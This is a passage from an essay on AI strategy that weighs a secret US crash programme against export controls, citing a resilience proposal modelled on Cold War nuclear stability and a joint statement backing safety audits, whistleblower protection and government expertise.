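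The weakness of this method is that a policy can change which world exists. A secret American crash programme, designed for a world in which China is already racing, might persuade China to start. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that belief in a lasting first-mover advantage could itself drive a dangerous race. They propose making America's AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country confident that it can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack to prevent it.

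Some measures make sense whether or not self-improvement takes off. In a joint statement in Asterisk, the AI 2027 group, Narayanan and Kapoor support independent safety audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that today's AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that wider use of AI can help defenders prepare. Audits and whistleblowers could reveal early that self-improvement had taken off.

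A Manhattan Project for AI would be much harder to justify than export controls under both accounts. If breakthroughs proved easy to copy, the government would have paid for systems that its rivals soon had too. Export controls cost less and are easier to reverse, though any chip industry they had led China to build would remain.
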